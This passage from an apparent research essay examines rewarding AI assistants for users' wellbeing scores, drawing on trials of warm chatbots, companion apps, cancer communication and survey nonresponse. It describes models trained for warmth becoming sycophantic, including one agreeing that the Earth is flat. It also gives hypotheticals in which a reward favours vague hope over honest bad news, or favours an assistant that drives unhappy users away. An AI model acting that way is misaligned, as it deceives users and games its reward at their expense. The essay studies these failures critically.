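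The trial tests an idea from addiction research, that a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions and tended to grow over the month, even as people felt less understood. Those who had talked to a warm version were also more eager to seek AI companionship in the future.

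Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because ordinary fluctuations in ratings would put a good number of people in this group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had warm, emotional conversations instead of cold, political ones.

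None of this made people's mental health measurably better or worse. On a combined score from standard scales for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. People who discussed their emotions ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics.

These effects are causal because participants were randomly assigned to versions. But much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and parting from a good friend would also make people sad. Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether participants had become worse at handling their problems alone.

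A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab has a similar gap. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured emotional dependence, including distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. After a week the average was only 1.45.

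In the trial's best-known result, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month might well talk for longer. The range of daily use was also narrow, with an average of about five minutes and a maximum of 28.

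The results for voice and topic are closer to causal. People who used either voice scored slightly lower for dependence than people who typed. People given personal topics also scored slightly lower than those who could choose freely, but they were slightly lonelier. Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for time spent, though, and using a voice increased that time. Loneliness fell a little across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop as easily as ChatGPT could.

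### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants were using ChatGPT on other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

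Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. People in the fourteen-day group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. The group didn't work noticeably more or less. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people were still answering by then.

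The comparison is causal but has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for a fortnight may have expected to feel more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the fortnight ended, compared with 14% of the other group, which could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout rates.

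Mood and general wellbeing barely changed when people in the trial went two weeks without ChatGPT. If most users were like Omar, they should have felt worse, so this is good evidence against severe dependence among the people in the trial. But they had all agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, and Omar would probably have refused.

The trial also shows that taking an assistant away can sometimes reveal harm. ChatGPT seems to have replaced small conversations with other people, which resumed within days of its removal. Omar's lost skill would take longer to return, so a two-week break would measure his rating near its lowest. A break of several months might show it climbing from 3 back to 5 or higher, which would suggest that the assistant had been holding him back.

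### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Companion apps, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and Uguralp, Journal of Consumer Research, 2026) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of the paper's studies, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. Feeling heard was an important reason for the effect, and people underestimated how much the companion would help.

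Trials lasting several weeks have been less encouraging. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and others with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a very supportive AI companion, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the AI companion did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

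The results are compatible if a chat comforts someone for an evening without making them less lonely in general.

Surveys of people who already use AI companions find worse outcomes, but lonely people are more likely to seek companions out. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who did so reported lower wellbeing. The link was stronger among people who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves, though intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. Because the study surveyed people only once, it can't show whether companionship made people unhappy or unhappy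 people wanted companionship.

Following people over time helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the clear result was that people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more.

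Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. Their engagement at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. The study measured current use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so an unhappy year could have caused all three results.

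A developer with millions of users would face the same difficulty. If lonely people use an assistant most, its heaviest users will have poor scores even if it is helping them.

### What a wellbeing reward would favour

None of the models in these studies was trained on wellbeing scores, so the studies can't show what such training would produce, but they do show which behaviours would have earned a reward. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a reward based on how engaging people found a conversation would have favoured the warm versions, especially at first. A reward based on the four-week depression, anxiety and wellbeing scales would have favoured neither these nor the other versions. Switching to those scales would remove one of the pressures that make assistants clingy. The flattery that Cheng and colleagues observed bringing people back would also earn nothing unless the scores improved.

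A daily mood rating would be riskier. People felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, although the benefit faded over the month. Training an assistant on mood ratings taken straight after each chat would therefore reward it for being warmer.

A slower reward could still favour dependence if the replies that make users dependent also help them while they have access to the assistant. Suppose the assistant could either calm Omar down before each conversation or coach him to manage by himself. The coaching is less comfortable and leaves him with a wellbeing score of 5.5, whether or not he has the assistant.

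| Approach | With the assistant | Without it | Six-month reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming Omar every time | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| Coaching him | 5.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

Training would favour calming him. Waiting another year would not change this as long as he kept his access and his ratings stayed the same, because the 3 would never enter the data.

If he did lose access and came back, the data would be even more misleading. Suppose the system treats his rating of 3 on returning as a new starting point, and he is back at 6 two weeks later. The assistant then gets a reward of +3 for its calming replies. With a user who had learned to cope, and who came back at 5.5 and stayed there, it would get nothing. The assistant would get the larger reward for relieving distress it had helped to cause.

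A developer could avoid that error by always subtracting Omar's original 5. To count the loss, it would also have to include ratings from periods without the assistant. If those periods had equal weight, calming would average a rating of 4.5 and get a reward of −0.5, while coaching would still get +0.5. But the developer would have to schedule the breaks at random, since people who choose to take a break may be doing unusually well or badly. Zhao and colleagues could pay volunteers to stay away for a fortnight, but taking support away from someone with severe depression to improve a training signal would be much harder to defend.

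The choice of questionnaire also affects whether dependence shows up in the score. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, loneliness changed while general mood and wellbeing did not. Neither the PHQ-9 nor the GAD-7 includes a question about loneliness, so an assistant could replace a user's conversations with other people for some time before either score changed.

### Support that someone always needs

An assistant shouldn't always try to make itself unnecessary. People are not meant to cope with everything alone, and some needs are permanent. For example, an 84-year-old widower who can't leave his flat, and whose friends have mostly died, might talk to the assistant every evening. He rates his life at 6 and would rate it at 3 if he lost the assistant, the same numbers as Omar. But if he would also have been at 3 if he had never used it, the whole 3 points are a benefit, as with insulin, and coaching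 him towards independence would only make his evenings worse.

Many cases are less extreme. Someone with chronic pain may want company at four in the morning, when it would be unreasonable to ring a friend. Someone else may be too ashamed of a problem to tell another person about it yet. A chatbot is always available, and many people find it less judgmental. De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that the comfort is real while it lasts. The longer trials found little lasting benefit on average, but they don't rule out a large one for people with nobody else to talk to. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the largest group of participants, 45%, came to like the AI more as they grew more attached to it, which is how an ordinary friendship develops.

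The definition of dependence allows for all of this because it is based on loss of ability, not amount of use. But Omar and the widower give the same answers as each other, both while they have the assistant and when they lose it. They differ in how each would be living if he had never had it. For the widower, that could depend on whether his daughter used to visit on Sundays and stopped because he seemed content.

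## What happens to honest bad news and justified distress?

If the widower's daughter has stopped visiting because he seems content, he has something to be sad about, and an assistant that helps him notice it will spoil his evening. Cases like his suggest an argument against rewarding an assistant for users' moods:

1. Some distress fits the facts of a person's situation.
2. A reward computed from mood or symptoms counts all distress against the assistant, whether it fits or not.
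3. Some replies cause distress because they help people see their situation truly.
4. So the reward penalises those replies, and training makes them rarer.

The second premise follows from how the questionnaires work. The PHQ-9 records how often someone has felt down, but not what they felt down about. The third is familiar to anyone who has had to deliver a diagnosis. If two replies are both harmless to say and one leaves people feeling better, training will favour that one, even if it tells them very little. This can happen without the assistant lying or wanting to deceive anyone. The first premise needs more explanation, because it is not obvious what it means for a feeling to fit the facts.

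### When an emotion fits

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when it presents its object accurately. Fear presents its object as a threat, so it fits if the object is threatening. Whether an emotion is morally good is a separate matter. Olson (2023), reviewing their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it is unpleasant.

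Warranted negative emotion is distress that fits the person's situation. Four examples show how rewarding an assistant for improving users' moods could work against it.

Grief is a fitting response to the death of a loved one. An assistant could ease a new widow's grief by keeping her busy and steering her away from the subject. But the fact that her grief is fitting doesn't determine how long it should last. Her loss will be just as great in ten years, and few people think she should still feel it as she did in the first week.

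Guilt is fitting when someone has done wrong or betrayed a person close to them. A man who has spent his mother's savings would feel better if the assistant told him that anyone under the same pressure would have done it too, but he would be less likely to pay her back. Olson describes D'Arms and Jacobson's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. They admire the driver for feeling guilty but deny that his guilt is fitting, so an assistant could comfort him by truthfully telling him that he was not at fault.

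Anger is a justified response to abuse. If a woman's partner hits her, an assistant might calm her by dwelling on how stressed he has been, and everything it says could be true. Her anger is still justified, even if acting on it would put her in more danger, so an honest assistant can take her side without encouraging her to confront him.

Fear of a breast lump is harder to classify, because most lumps are harmless. In one sense the fear is justified only if the lump is cancer, but neither the woman nor the assistant knows yet whether it is, and some fear is in proportion to the evidence they have. The fear also gives her a reason to see a doctor. Telling her "It's probably nothing" would be true and would lower her GAD-7 score for two weeks, but it could also lead her to delay the appointment.

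A questionnaire can't show which feelings fit the situation. In an interview, *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (Scarantino, 2016), D'Arms describes a teenager who is convinced that there is nothing wrong with being gay but still feels deeply ashamed of it, because his family and society condemn it. The teenager thinks shame is the wrong response. That isn't a claim about how he or anyone else feels, so no survey of feelings could show whether he is right. He and the man who spent his mother's savings could have identical scores.

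The theory's obvious weakness is that nobody has explained very well how to tell which emotions are fitting. Olson makes this complaint, and adds that if an emotion were fitting just because it reflected a deep and widespread human concern, hostility to strangers might qualify. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it wouldn't undermine anger too. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a detector of fitting emotions, but a less serious one for the argument above, which needs only some clear cases, such as grief at a death.

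### Distress that passes and distress that doesn't

Some treatments make people feel worse before they feel better. In exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias and panic, a person deliberately and repeatedly faces what they fear. Suppose Priya once felt faint in a supermarket and has avoided supermarkets ever since. Leaving the shop, or never going in, brings her relief, but it also prevents her from finding out that she wouldn't have collapsed. Her therapist asks her to predict what will happen, then go in and resist the urge to leave. For the first few weeks she is more anxious than when she stayed at home. After repeated visits without collapsing, she learns to stop expecting it.

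Her GAD-7 total might rise from 11 to 14 after two weeks and then fall to 5 after three months. A reward equal to the drop in her score would be −3 at two weeks and +6 at three months. If trained on the two-week reward, the assistant might learn to recommend ordering groceries online. The early rise isn't universal. In a 2002 study of 76 women receiving exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress, Edna Foa and colleagues found that only a minority had a reliable worsening of symptoms when they began to revisit the trauma in imagination. Those women benefited about as much as the rest and were no more likely to drop out.

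For Priya, the developer can solve the problem by waiting, as with other delayed benefits, because her fear of supermarkets didn't fit the facts and went away when she faced it. When distress does fit the facts, waiting may not help, because the distress may not ease.

Suppose a woman has incurable cancer and about four months to live. She asks the assistant what her scan results mean. If it gently tells her the truth, she rates her life at 4 out of 10 in each of four monthly surveys. If it offers vague hope, saying that everyone responds differently and that new treatments appear all the time, she rates her life at 6 each month. She dies after the fourth survey, so no later score corrects the totals of 16 and 24.

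Changing the time horizon doesn't help, since the vague, hopeful answer scores 2 points higher at every survey. Subtracting her starting score doesn't help either, because it lowers both scores by the same amount. Her ratings don't capture the harms of the vague answer. She may not write a will or tell her brother what she wanted to say, and her family would have to live with that after the last survey. She may also spend some of her four months on treatment she would have refused if she had understood what it could do.

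### What patients think of candid doctors

Margaret's numbers are based on the assumption that the truth makes people feel worse. The evidence from cancer care is mixed, and much of it concerns what patients think of their doctors rather than how they feel.

*Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) covered 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy can extend life by weeks or months in such cases, and may relieve symptoms, but it can't cure the disease. When interviewers asked how likely a cure was, 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave an answer other than "not at all likely".

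Patients also reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave enough information, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. Those who gave their doctors perfect marks were more likely to be wrong about a cure.

| Communication score (0–100) | Lung cancer, mistaken or unsure | Colorectal cancer, mistaken or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
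| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjustment for education, income and other differences, the odds of a mistaken answer were 1.9 times as high in the top group as in the bottom one. Weeks and colleagues warn that honest cancer doctors may get lower ratings. They also cite earlier research in which patients would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but not for a substantially longer life without a cure. A mistaken belief about a cure can therefore change which treatment a patient agrees to.

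The study didn't record what the doctors said, so it can't show that candour lowered their ratings. Hopeful people may rate everything more highly, including their doctors. In a letter about the study, Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol suggest that patients who say a cure is likely may be expressing a positive attitude instead of estimating their chances, which would make the misunderstanding less common than it looks. *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, a more recent study of 986 people with advanced cancer, found a similar pattern. About 74% misjudged whether treatment could cure them, and patients with more optimistic expectations were more satisfied with their care.

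Other studies have found no sign that frankness harms patients. In 2008 Alexi Wright and colleagues reported on 332 people with advanced cancer, 37% of whom had discussed their wishes for the end of life with a doctor. Those who had were not significantly more depressed or worried than those who hadn't, and they received less aggressive treatment in their last week of life. In a 2015 study, Andrea Enzinger and colleagues asked 590 people with advanced cancer about their prognosis. Most wanted to know their life expectancy, but fewer than a fifth recalled a doctor telling them. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences, those who did recall it were no sadder or more anxious than the others, and rated their relationship with the doctor no worse.

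These studies are observational too, and doctors may speak more openly to patients who seem able to bear it. Still, the studies make it doubtful that Margaret's ratings would have to differ by 2 points every month. If a skilful explanation left her rating at 6, the assistant would earn the same reward whether or not it told her, and something else would have to make it honest.

### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

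Rewarding an assistant for better moods would probably make it sound warmer, as it did in Tencent's experiment with a simulated friend. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how a warmer tone affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

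The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and was 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who was feeling low suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model responded with sympathy and agreement.

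The models mostly showed no decline on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. To check whether the training process was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals, or better.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained smaller models on three versions: the original replies, replies rewritten to be warm, and replies whose tone suited the topic. The table gives the change in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

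| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14 | +2 | −9 |
| Resisting common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −6 |
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 | −8 | +20 |

Training on the original replies, with no added warmth, did as much damage as training on the warm ones, and often more. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions. That explains their own results well, but not why the cold models in the earlier study, which had the same mismatch, didn't get worse. The two research teams used different models and quite different amounts of data, which may explain part of the disagreement.

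Shi and colleagues also report effects of warmth that the mismatch can't explain. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, reduced its general-knowledge score from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for empathy, its empathy improved but its factual recall and honesty declined. That experiment is the closest of these to a wellbeing reward, but it was a single run on one small model.

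Neither study used wellbeing scores, and trivia questions are very different from Margaret's scan. Still, the studies suggest that a developer should test for accuracy with upset users as well as calm ones. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the untrained Llama model sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by recommending crisis support without answering the question, which would be little help to someone who has just found a lump.

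### Is the truth worth a worse mood?

Hedonists believe that how well a person's life goes depends only on how it feels to them. If they are right and Margaret feels better with vague hope, vague hope is better for her. A hedonist would still count her family's feelings, and might favour honesty as a general policy because people who can't trust their assistant will worry more. But the truth would have no value to Margaret apart from how it affects her experience.

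Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the standard reply to the view that only experience matters. The machine would give someone any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it all to be real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. If only experience mattered, they would have no reason to refuse.

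Critics think people may refuse the machine for other reasons, such as attachment to the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students whether they would leave if they learned they had been in the machine all along. 46% chose to stay when told nothing about their real life, and 87% when told they were really in prison. This weakens Nozick's argument, although about half of the first group would still have given up a familiar life for an unknown one just because it was real. Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism differently, arguing that people may value contact with reality because it usually makes them happier, and keep that preference in imaginary cases where it doesn't.

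A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute to decide what to tell Margaret, since she can say whether she wants to know. Many people say they do. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 adults with mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Respondents ranked honesty above warmth, and 87.6% called it very or extremely important. But people may not reward what they say they want. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to replies that told them they were right.

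Another reply is to use a life-satisfaction rating instead of a mood score. Margaret might feel sad every day and still judge her life more favourably because she had made peace with her brother. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, she could agree more strongly that she had got the important things she wanted. An assistant whose honesty helped her make peace with him would then earn a reward that it would not get from a mood score.

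This would help in some cases, but a person can be satisfied with a life they are mistaken about. A man who doesn't know that his wife is deceiving him may sincerely rate his life 9 out of 10. The philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that satisfaction counts as wellbeing only if it is informed and the person's own, and a score gives no evidence of either.

The strongest argument for a mood-based reward is that much distress doesn't fit the facts. People with depression often feel worthless when they aren't, and many people are terrified of flying even though they know it is safe. In such cases, the truth can bring relief. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants' most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62%, was that they didn't want to burden or worry anyone. Experiments by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley suggest that people underestimate how willing others are to help and how good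 helping makes them feel. An assistant that told users this might improve both their mood and their understanding, though Varadarajan and colleagues caution that such findings may not apply in a crisis or an unsafe relationship.

If most users' distress is like this, a mood-based reward will favour honesty more often than it discourages it. But a model that can single out a small minority of users, as the one Williams and colleagues studied did, could learn to be candid with people whom the truth will cheer up and vague with people like Margaret.

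### Would honesty rules be enough?

A developer could keep the wellbeing reward and add a separate rule against deception. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot safety, includes a conversation in which a chatbot seems to follow such a rule. A distressed teenager asks it to say "I love you" without qualification, because that would make the night less bad. The chatbot won't present the words as its own feeling, but it says that the teenager deserves love and tenderness. A reward based on the teenager's mood that night might well have favoured saying "I love you" as asked.

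Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. The methods would work best for checkable statements, such as those about the shape of the Earth. It is harder to prevent an assistant from misleading people with selective truths. Weeks and colleagues describe research in which doctors told patients that their cancer was incurable, then moved quickly to the treatment schedule. Both doctors and patients preferred talking about the schedule, and the patients came away with false hope although nobody had lied to them.

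Suppose that an assistant could also promise Margaret a cure, which would raise her ratings to 7, and that the developer deducts 10 points for a lie.

| Reply | Four surveys | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a cure | 28 | −10 | 18 |
| Vague hope | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| The truth | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The penalty rules out the lie, but a vaguely hopeful answer still scores highest. A better rule would also penalise leaving out what the user needs to know, but somebody has to judge what that is, and the answer depends on the patient. Margaret may have asked a direct question, while another patient may have made clear she would rather not hear any figures.

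Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a different correction. They argue that ordinary training confuses relieving distress with being useful, and want to subtract a penalty when a reply's emotional tone is too close to the user's:

R = H − 0.1 × max(0, s − 0.3)

where H is the reward for helpfulness and s is the similarity in tone. If s is 0.8, the penalty is 0.05. The idea is to stop an assistant from echoing a teenager's panic about friendships, but Jiao and colleagues haven't tested it, and tone is a poor guide to honesty. A sorrowful reply to Margaret's sorrow could incur the penalty even if every word were true, while a cheerful evasion would escape it.

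A developer could instead reward candour directly when a user has asked for the truth. For Margaret, the bonus would have to exceed 8 points, the difference between 24 and 16. A developer who set it that high would be deciding, before seeing any scores, that her mood should not determine whether she learns that she is dying.

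## Whose answers would the model learn from?

Margaret fills in all four of her surveys, but many users of a real assistant would ignore theirs. The replies they received would have no score, so the assistant would learn only from the people who answer, and they may be doing better than the people who don't.

Some users see the form and close it, which is nonresponse. Others answer the first survey but have left by the next one, which is attrition. A form that appears when people open the app also misses anyone who has stopped opening it.

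### Why a score is missing

Sometimes scores are missing by chance, as when a server fault loses one form in ten. The average of the remaining scores is then less precise, but it is no more likely to be too high than too low.

Sometimes the developer has a record of why some users answer less often than others. Suppose students answer half as often as pensioners. If, within each group, people who improved are as likely to answer as people who got worse, the developer can count each student's answer twice and get the right average. Statisticians call the absent answers "missing at random", a confusing name because the chance of answering depends on whether the user is a student.

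In the hardest case, the outcome itself stops people from reporting it. A man whose depression has deepened may not have the energy to answer nine questions about it. His age, past scores and hours of use may all match those of a man who has recovered, so the developer can't tell from its records whether the one who didn't answer has got worse or recovered. Statisticians call this nonignorable nonresponse. According to Sverchkov's *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, most survey adjustments assume that answers are missing at random, and in practice they often aren't.

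### A worse model with a better score

The size of the error follows from a short formula. Give each user a probability p of answering and an outcome y. The average among those who answer then differs from the average among all users by

bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where p̄ is the average probability of answering. Cov(p, y) is the covariance, which is the average of p × y minus the product of the two separate averages. It is positive when people with better outcomes are more likely to answer. If it is zero, there is no bias, however few people answer. Otherwise, the same covariance does more damage when the response rate is low.

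Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users improve and 400 get worse. Of those who improve, 50% reply to the survey, compared with 20% of those who get worse. The developer receives 300 good reports and 80 bad ones, so 79% of replies show improvement, though only 60% of users improved. The formula gives the same gap. If p is a user's probability of replying, and y is 1 for a user who improved and 0 for one who got worse, then the average of p × y is 0.30, the average of p is 0.38, and the average of y is 0.60. The covariance is 0.30 − (0.38 × 0.60) = 0.072, and dividing it by 0.38 gives a bias of 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

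Now the developer tries a new model. Only 500 users improve, but those who get worse have become even less likely to reply.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who improve | 600 | 500 |
| Users who get worse | 400 | 500 |
| Response rate if improved | 50% | 50% |
| Response rate if worse | 20% | 10% |
| Good reports | 300 | 250 |
| Bad reports | 80 | 50 |
| Share of replies showing improvement | 79% | 83% |

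Training on these replies would favour the new model, even though that model leaves 100 more people worse off. Surveying 100 million users wouldn't fix this, because the percentages would be the same. The developer would have a more precise estimate of wellbeing among the people who reply, but still not among all users.

The order reversed because the new model changed who replied, not just because few users did. If the users who got worse had still replied 20% of the time, 71% of replies from the new model's users would have shown improvement, and training would have rejected the model.

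A steady pattern of nonresponse can still bias what the assistant learns. If nurses on night shifts rarely answer surveys, the assistant will learn its advice about sleep mostly from people who sleep at night. *USM* (2024), which describes a video recommender trained on survey answers, reports that the number of surveys someone has submitted before is one of the most useful predictors of whether they will submit another. A fairly small group of frequent respondents could therefore have a large influence on how the assistant treats everyone.

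### How an assistant can change who answers

An assistant talks to its users throughout the two weeks before the survey, so it can affect how they feel and whether they stay long enough to report it.

Suppose a user, Ines, says the breathing exercises haven't helped. If the assistant responds with a brisk list of more exercises, she deletes the app and reports no score, so that reply gets no reward or penalty. If it patiently asks what went wrong, she stays but is still depressed, and her PHQ-9 depression score goes from 15 to 17, so the patient reply gets a reward of −2. Other people who get the brisk list do report scores, but they are mostly people who like exercises and found them useful. A reward model trained on the reported scores would therefore score the brisk list higher. The assistant could come to drive unhappy users away even though nothing in its training was aimed at that.

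A cheerful conversation just before the wellbeing form appears could raise the score, both by making the user's answers more positive and by making the user more willing to fill in the form.

A little evidence suggests that unhappy users do leave. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used a language model to rate the tone of messages that 372 Google programmers sent to a coding assistant. Those who had stopped using it a month later had been more negative beforehand. The correlation was only 0.15, though, and programmers may leave a tool for many reasons.

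The rules for showing a survey can also exclude unhappy users. The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with a video and trains its recommender on the answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) explains that the question appears only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge the video, but it excludes those who dislike it enough to swipe away sooner.

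### How few people answer

Response rates inside products are tiny. Google's programmers gave a thumbs up or down to about 0.6% of messages, and did so at least once in 2% of conversations. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside an online product, whose most active users were the most likely to receive it. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on it less than 2% of the time, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer, which makes answers rarer than even the hearts at Meta.

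People who sign up for a wellbeing programme would surely answer more often than this. StayWell's participants answered most of their daily mood questions, but they had joined a trial and only had to send one number each time.

Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, estimated the satisfaction of customers who left no rating. They studied about 167,000 text chats between Samsung customers and human support agents. Customers rated only 16.2% of the chats, and 79.7% of those ratings were neutral or better. The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfied customers, then ran it on the unrated ones. It predicted that only 45.5% of the customers who left no rating would have given a neutral or better one. Nobody could check these predictions, and the network may have misclassified chats that differed from those it was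 trained on.

Life-satisfaction ratings may be especially vulnerable to nonresponse bias. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris, 2026) examines a survey of about 3,000 Americans in which roughly 65% of the people approached did not take part. Participants also rated the interview, and those who were less satisfied with their lives tended to like it less. Lafférs and colleagues treated a low rating as a sign of reluctance, and extrapolated from reluctant participants to people who refused altogether.

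| Answer | Usual weighting | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Most satisfied with life | 19% | 9% |
| Not satisfied at all | 2% | 15% |

The same correction barely changed the results on the death penalty. This fits the idea that unhappiness, unlike political opinions, keeps people from answering. But unhappy people may judge interviews more harshly without being less willing to do one. Lafférs and colleagues present the result as an illustration of how sensitive the figures are, and call for further work.

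### Therapy patients whose final scores are missing

Researchers rarely know how people who don't respond are doing. One exception is in Doncaster and Newham, where the NHS tested the service that became NHS Talking Therapies. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) reports that patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, so even those who quit had a recent score on record. Among patients who came at least twice, the services had final scores for 99.6% in Doncaster and 88.3% in Newham.

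The services also gave patients another symptom questionnaire in the conventional way, at the start, at every sixth session and at the end. Only 6% of patients in Doncaster and 56% in Newham had a final score on it. An employment questionnaire had similar gaps. Clark and colleagues could use the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores to see how the patients with missing forms had done.

Patients who had completed the conventional forms improved, on average, 1.72 times as much as those who hadn't. If half of a service's patients completed the forms and the service counted only them, it would overstate its average effect by about a quarter. One likely reason is that patients with missing forms had attended fewer sessions, often because they had dropped out.

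Surveys sent after a longer wait get fewer replies. Clark and colleagues posted questionnaires to former patients about ten months after treatment and phoned those who didn't reply, but only 51% of those contacted in Doncaster and 36% in Newham answered. In Doncaster, those who answered had finished treatment with lower depression scores than patients in general, though the researchers found no such difference in Newham. A developer who surveyed users like Helen after six months, to avoid rewarding short-lived comfort, would probably see a similar drop in replies.

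The 99.6% figure also leaves out people who came once or never. In 2017–18, 60% of referrals to the national service didn't reach the two sessions that count as completing treatment, according to *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report*. In Doncaster, staff often read the questions out over the phone at the start of a session. An app could ask for a PHQ-9 before every conversation, but many people who open it at three in the morning would give up before finishing it.

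### Apps, chatbots and Ash

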